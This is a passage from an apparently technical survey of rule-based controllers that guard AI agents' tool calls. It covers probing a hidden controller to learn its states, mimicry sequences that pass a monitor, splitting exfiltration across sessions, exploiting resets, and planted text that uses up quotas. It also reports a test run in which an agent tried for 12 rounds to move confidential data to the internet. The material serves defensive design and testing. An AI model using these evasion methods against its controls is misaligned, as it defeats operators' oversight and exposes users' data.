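| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.0% | 43.3% | 100% |

The repeated 50% suggests that the checks of single calls stopped one type of attack completely and missed the other, although the published results don't separate the types. The solver blocked no harmless payments and took 0.44 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 15 seconds for the judge.

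The experiment shows that keeping track of the total transferred helps, but not that using a solver helps. Wu and colleagues didn't include a rule like the one-line transfer cap in the comparison, though it would have blocked the same split transfers. A solver is more useful when many conditions interact, and it can report which rules an action contradicts.

Their proof that splitting always fails relies on the total never going down. Their published rules don't exclude negative amounts, so the format check or the payment tool has to reject them.

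The question they put to the solver also needs care. Let $s$ be the current state, $j$ the proposed action and $\Phi$ the rules. The controller allows the action if

$$s \wedge j \wedge \Phi$$

is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of values makes all three true. This is enough when every value is known, as in the transfer test. But suppose a rule forbids transfers abroad and the recipient's country is missing. The solver can then assume a domestic recipient, find no contradiction and allow the transfer. A stricter controller would ask whether $s \wedge j \wedge \neg\Phi$ is satisfiable, in other words whether the action could break a rule, and refuse if so.

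Wu and colleagues describe another run, in which Kimi K2.5 tried for 12 rounds to move confidential data from an internal network to the internet. Once the agent had read the data, a rule barred its session from the public network, and the agent eventually gave up. The rule is another form of Schneider's ban on sending after reading. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only the written rules, so an agent can exploit whatever those rules omit.

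### Exact rules about facts that a model judges

Amounts and tool names are easy for code to read, but many rules that people care about refer to meaning. Some of FORGE's airline rules, for instance, depend on the reason a customer gives for cancelling. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuadSentinel*, apply exact logic to such rules throughout. A language model translates a written policy into yes-or-no facts and logical rules before the agent starts, and people can correct the result. "Do not publish sensitive information" becomes

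$$\neg(\text{sensitive} \wedge \text{published})$$

During the run, a language model reads each message and tool call and decides which facts are true. To save time, it considers only the most relevant facts and any that the current tool's rules require. The others keep their previous values. Code then checks the facts against the rules. The logic of this check can't go wrong, but if the model has failed to recognise a password as sensitive, the check finds no violation.

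The result of the logic isn't final either. When a rule is broken, another language model, the referee, decides whether to block the action, and a stronger model reviews its refusals. Yang and colleagues tested this arrangement on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests with harmless counterparts. The published percentages correspond to 88 tasks of each kind:

| Version | Harmful tasks missed | Harmless tasks blocked |
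|---|---|---|
| Referee's refusals reviewed | 13 of 88 | 2 of 88 |
| Single referee, no review | 0 of 88 | 30 of 88 |

The review made the system far more usable, but 13 harmful tasks got through that the single referee would have blocked. In both versions, the balance between usability and safety depends on a model's judgement, even though the rules are exact. Considering every fact at each step didn't reduce the misses, and it raised the share of harmless tasks blocked from 2.3% to 7.4%, probably because each additional judgement is another chance of error. QuadSentinel roughly doubled the agent's token use and added a third to its running time.

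Yang and colleagues assume that an attacker can write some of the text their models read, but not the rules or the stored facts. They keep this text separate from the models' instructions and remove phrases that look like commands, but warn that a skilled attacker could still mislead the model that judges the facts. AgentHarm consists of harmful requests to the agent, not attacks on its guard, so the 13 misses show how often the system fails when nobody is trying to deceive it.

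## How can an attacker find and use the weak transitions?

A controller can follow its rules exactly and still permit harm if one of its transitions is wrong or lacks a guard. An attacker must find that transition before using it. Attackers usually can't see the rules, so they must infer the controller's structure from its responses.

### What an outsider can observe

The basic signal for an attacker is whether a step succeeds. A customer in a support chat sees every reply, but someone who plants text in an email may learn only whether a message arrives at an outside address. If nothing arrives, the model may have ignored the text or the controller may have refused the call, and the attacker can't tell which.

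The wording of a refusal, such as "Write the summary before sending an email", can reveal both the missing step and what it unlocks. Responses can also identify the software. De Ruiter and Poll (2015), in *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations*, reconstructed the state machines of several programs that implement TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections. Each machine was different, so an outsider could identify the program from its responses.

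If a controller asks a language model to judge only the doubtful calls, an attacker can also recognise those calls by the long pause, because the model takes far longer than a solver or a table lookup. Smaller timing differences are harder to detect because the agent's own response time varies by seconds.

Some changes of state show up only later. When GnuTLS, one of the programs in the TLS study, received a keep-alive message while setting up a connection, the set-up continued normally until it failed at the last step. An observer who looked only at the immediate response would have missed the change.

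### Learning a hidden machine from its responses

*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) showed that a learner can reconstruct a finite automaton exactly by using two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the automaton accepts a particular sequence. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete guess at the automaton and is either told that the guess is correct or given a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the guess is wrong.

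D'Souza (2020), in *Model Learning*, presents a variant that suits controllers better, in which a membership query returns the machine's response to every step. Suppose a controller lets an agent read tickets as often as it likes but send only one email, and only after reading a ticket. A refusal leaves the state unchanged. The controller has three states:

| State | `read_ticket` | `send_email` |
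|---|---|---|
| Start | go to Ticket read | refuse |
| Ticket read | stay | go to Email sent |
| Email sent | stay | refuse |

The learner knows only the names of the two tools. It tries short sequences, each in a fresh session, and records how the controller responds to the next call:

| Calls so far | Next call is `read_ticket` | Next call is `send_email` |
|---|---|---|
| None | allow | refuse |
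| `send_email` (refused) | allow | refuse |
| `read_ticket` | allow | allow |
| `read_ticket`, `read_ticket` | allow | allow |
| `read_ticket`, `send_email` | allow | refuse |

Only two patterns occur, so the learner builds a hypothesis with two states in which sending an email leads back to the start. An equivalence query returns the counterexample `read_ticket`, `send_email`, `read_ticket`, `send_email`. The hypothesis allows the second email, but the controller blocks it.

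The learner can now separate two situations that looked the same. Reading a ticket makes an email possible at the start, but not after the first email. The learner therefore adds a third state and a two-step test ("read, then send") that distinguishes that state from the starting one. It repeats its queries with this test, and its next guess is correct.

The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* give an upper limit on the work. If the smallest automaton for the target has $m$ states and $|\Sigma|$ events, and the longest counterexample has $n$ events, the learner needs at most $m$ equivalence queries and about

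$$m^2(1+|\Sigma|) + m\log_2 n$$

membership queries. For an automaton with 450 states and 15 tools, the size of Dang's customer-service example, the first term alone is about 3.2 million.

An attacker who knows the design needs far fewer. Praetor's states consist of the last few tool names, so the attacker already knows the states and only has to discover which calls each one permits. This helps explain why the attacker in Dang's test could recover most of the permitted transitions with so little effort.

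### Noise, limited attempts and missing resets

Angluin's learner gets a correct answer to every query, but an attacker usually doesn't. Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, when they applied the method to servers they didn't control. A slow reply could look like no reply, and a single address could lead to several machines running different software. When answers conflicted, the researchers repeated the query seven times and took the most common answer. They obtained models for 1,304 of the 7,337 domains on their list.

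Repeating a query and taking the majority answer helps a lot if errors are rare and independent. When each answer is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of seven is wrong about 0.3% of the time. At an error rate of 30%, the majority is still wrong about 13% of the time. An agent adds another source of noise because an outsider can't submit tool calls directly and can only write text that might lead the model to propose one.

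Nobody answers equivalence queries for an attacker either. The usual substitute is to test the guess on many sequences and look for a mismatch. According to the survey that D'Souza reproduces, finitely many tests can't prove a guess correct unless the number of states has a known limit. Each test also uses up one of the attacker's attempts and may get an account blocked.

Finally, membership queries start from the initial state, so the learner needs a way to return there. If a new chat session clears the controller's state, the attacker can reset it by opening one, but state that belongs to the account, such as a daily transfer total, doesn't reset on demand. Some learning algorithms work without resets by using input sequences whose responses reveal which state the machine has reached, but noisy responses make this difficult as well.

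These obstacles make it hard to learn the whole machine, which an attacker rarely needs. One usable transition is enough.

### State-machine testing

A defender can apply the same method without most of these obstacles, because testers can reset a test copy at will and query it without limits or being blocked. De Ruiter and Poll used this method on nine TLS implementations. Learning a model took between a few minutes and just over eight hours. They then inspected each model for unexpected states and extra paths to the exchange of data, and found new security flaws in three of the implementations.

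The clearest faulty transition was in Java's implementation. When a connection is set up, each side announces that it will encrypt everything from then on. If a client left out this announcement, the server carried on as if the client had sent it, but continued to accept unencrypted data. The programs at both ends would have treated the connection as secure, although anyone who intercepted it could have read or altered what the client sent. Oracle fixed the flaw in January 2015. A customer-service table that lets an agent skip the summary and send the email has the same kind of fault.

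*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) describes why such faults arise. A TLS program must support several versions and options, and each combination may require a different order of messages. Programmers therefore have to merge several state machines into one. A company that adds one workflow after another to an agent's controller faces a similar problem.

If a controller's transition table is in code, the basic test is to try every event in every state, including events the controller should refuse. The four-state table for the customer-service agent has 12 entries, and an automaton with 450 states and 15 tools has 6,750, which a program can test quickly.

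This only checks the states that the designers know about. Detecting hidden states requires longer test sequences, and with 15 tools, each additional step multiplies the number of sequences by 15. De Ruiter and Poll reduced the number of tests by not extending any sequence after the server closed the connection. In one comparison, this cut the test queries used to look for counterexamples from 68,578 to 4,126. A controller that halts after a violation therefore needs fewer test queries than one that lets the agent continue.

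The choice of events also limits what the tests can find. De Ruiter and Poll discovered the GnuTLS fault because they included keep-alive messages, which Beurdouche and colleagues left out of their tests. De Ruiter and Poll also note that their method would miss a deliberate back door that opens only after 100 repetitions of a message. Guards are harder to test because arguments can take too many values to try them all, but testers can concentrate on likely mistakes, such as negative amounts or values just above a limit. If a language model recognises the events, a correct result for one wording doesn't guarantee the same for another.

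### Mimicry

Even a controller that passes all these tests may permit a harmful sequence. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied this problem in monitors that learn a program's normal system calls, as Forrest and colleagues had proposed. Let $A$ be the set of traces that the monitor accepts and $M$ the set of traces that achieve the attacker's goal. Mimicry, which means reaching a harmful goal through steps that the monitor accepts as normal, is possible exactly when

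$$A \cap M \neq \varnothing$$

If finite automata describe both sets, a program can check this condition by building the product of the two automata and searching for a path that both accept. The defender can run this check as easily as the attacker.

Wagner and Soto applied it to pH, a monitor descended from the system of Forrest and colleagues. They trained pH on a file server's normal activity, then took an existing attack that pH detected and let their program insert extra system calls wherever these helped the attack avoid detection. Almost any system call can serve as padding, because a call with invalid arguments fails without doing anything, but the monitor still records it as an ordinary step.

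At first the program found no accepted version of the attack, because three of the attack's calls always raised an alarm. Wagner and Soto then changed the attack to do similar damage without those calls, and the program found an accepted sequence of more than 100 calls, eight of which did the harm. Wagner and Soto checked the sequence against the learned profile but didn't run the attack on a protected machine, and they tested only one attack on one server program. They concluded that the risk existed but that its size was unknown.

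The padding trick suggests that if reading the transaction history unlocks a payment, an agent's controller should change state only after the read succeeds, because a failed read gives the controller nothing to compare the payment with. Similarly, Shivakumar and colleagues accept a recipient's address only from a successful lookup. Limits on use, however, need to update even when a call fails, which is why Agenra counts failed calls against the quota.

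A tighter automaton makes $A$ smaller and leaves the attacker fewer paths. But if its events are only tool names, it can't prevent harm done through arguments, as in the customer-service table that allowed an email to the attacker. In Wagner and Soto's example, a monitor that ignores arguments can't distinguish opening a shared library from opening the password file.

Guards on arguments help, but they have gaps. A text guard may accept synonyms, and a transfer limit may ignore earlier transfers. Code also can't detect some harms by checking arguments. Wagner and Soto imagine a compromised mail program that changes "is" to "isn't" in some displayed messages without making any unusual system call. An agent that writes a misleading summary to the correct file poses the same problem.

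### Separate states and erased histories

An attacker may also be able to divide a harmful trace so that no controller sees all of it. Wagner and Soto describe this for programs that split into two processes. Most monitors ran a separate copy for each process, so an attacker could carry out half of the attack in each.

An attacker has more ways to split a task when the target is an agent. One session might read a customer's record and save a summary in a shared folder, and another might email the summary to an outsider. If each session has its own state, a ban on sending after reading a record doesn't apply to the second session. Praetor keeps a separate state for each session. The split-channel attack on D2 exploited a similar gap between email and a shared document.

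The defender can counter this by keeping one state for all the channels, but this has several drawbacks. The controller has to know which sessions and accounts belong together. It must also process calls one at a time, or at least perform each check and its state update as a single step. And one session's restrictions affect all the others. If ten sessions share a state and each has a 20% chance of reading a customer record, the chance that at least one reads a record is about 89%, and a ban on sending would then apply to all ten. FORGE avoids some of these problems by recording which agent has influenced which, but then it has to observe every route between them, including the shared folder.

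Resets cause the opposite problem, because the controller loses history it needs. A keep-alive message caused this fault in GnuTLS. At the end of the set-up, both sides compare a checksum of all the messages so far, to check that nobody has altered them. The keep-alive message erased the stored messages. If both sides lost their records at the same time, the comparison succeeded but no longer covered the earlier messages. De Ruiter and Poll thought this would be hard to exploit because of the timing, and the developers fixed it. In 2025, Maehren and colleagues still found 11 domains where an attacker could bypass the same protection.

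Whether it is safe to reset the controller to its start state depends on the rule. If the agent must read the history before it can pay anyone, the start state is the strictest one and a reset is only an inconvenience. But if the rule forbids the agent from sending anything after it reads a secret, the start state is the most permissive one, and a reset that leaves the secret in the agent's conversation or notes allows the agent to send it.

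Designers can store the state outside the conversation and clear a restriction only when the data that caused it is also gone. But restrictions then accumulate, and a long-running assistant may eventually be unable to send anything. Someone with the authority to lift a restriction then has to decide whether doing so is safe.

### Forcing the controller to refuse

An attacker who can't get a harmful call through may still be able to stop legitimate ones. Under the FIDES rules, an agent that has read untrusted text can't take important actions afterwards, so a single unsolicited email may be enough to block its work, even if the email contains no instructions.

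An attacker can also exploit limits on use. In Agenra's report task, the agent has permission to release one record. Unless the policy also restricts what goes into `Sanitize`, planted text can lead the agent to process the attacker's document instead, which uses up the permission and leaves the agent unable to release the real report. An attacker who can make calls fail could use up a quota in the same way, because failed calls still count toward it.

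Locking an account after the first hostile message has a similar side effect. It works well when the message comes from the account's owner, but if the rule also covers incoming email, anyone can lock the owner out by sending a suspicious email. Discarding the email and letting the session continue is safer, although it gives the sender more attempts.

Most evaluations leave out this kind of attack. Dang excludes denial of service against the firewall, and Tiffany and colleagues exclude text that persuades an agent to stop working. The harm from a forced refusal depends on the agent's job. Delaying a refund is usually better than letting an attacker steal it, but an attacker who keeps a hospital's scheduling agent from booking appointments does real damage.

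### How much a refusal should explain

De Ruiter and Poll describe the ideal state machine for a security protocol as having one correct path, or a few if the configuration requires them. Every other event should lead to the same error state, preferably with the same error code. Among the models they learned, the one for RSA BSAFE for Java fitted this description. Such a machine rejects events by default and gives an attacker very little information.

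Agents make honest mistakes, such as forgetting a lookup. With a uniform error that ends the session, such a mistake would make the task fail. The tests of Sapien and FORGE suggest that an informative refusal can help an agent correct its mistakes.

Brief refusals can also reveal a secret limit. Suppose a tool limits single transfers to a secret whole number of dollars between 0 and 1,023. An attacker who halves the range of possible limits with each attempt finds the limit in ten attempts, even if every refusal is just "no". Brief refusals still have some value, because every allowed attempt moves real money and every refused one leaves a record.

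A reasonable compromise is for a refusal to tell the agent what it needs to choose another step, such as "look up the recipient first", but withhold thresholds, stored addresses and lists of accepted values. A hijacked agent may pass on any explanation it receives, so the explanation should contain nothing that an attacker mustn't know. The full reason can go into a log for the operator. Dang's design records every blocked call in a tamper-evident log, so operators can look for a series of refusals that resembles probing.

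### Secret policies and fixed attack sets

Wagner and Soto considered it unwise to rely on the attacker's ignorance of the rules, even when the monitor on each machine has learned a different profile. Machines with the same software behave similarly, so an attacker can study several and keep the behaviour they have in common. The attacker needs only enough accepted sequences to build an attack, not the whole profile.

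Agents that share a model, a harness and a set of tools probably have similar policies. An attacker who obtains a copy of the product can probe it privately, just as a defender would, resetting it at will and sending as many queries as necessary. Policies generated for each task vary more, but the attacker can generate a few hundred for similar requests and look for common omissions. Secrecy can slow an attacker down and make probing more visible, but a designer should still check that the policy holds against someone who has read it.

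Tests with a fixed set of attacks can mislead for the same reason. Somebody chose the set as a sample of $M$ without regard to $A$, whereas a real attacker looks for a member of both. If a controller blocks 99 of the 100 attacks in a set, the attacker can use the remaining one. The worst-case analysis by Tiffany and colleagues came closer to what a real attacker does, because it searched each policy for a permitted sequence that reaches the attacker's goal.

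Outsiders can run this kind of test only if they have the controller. In 2002, Wagner and Soto found only one monitor whose source code they could download, and urged designers to publish complete implementations along with an analysis of how attackers might evade them.
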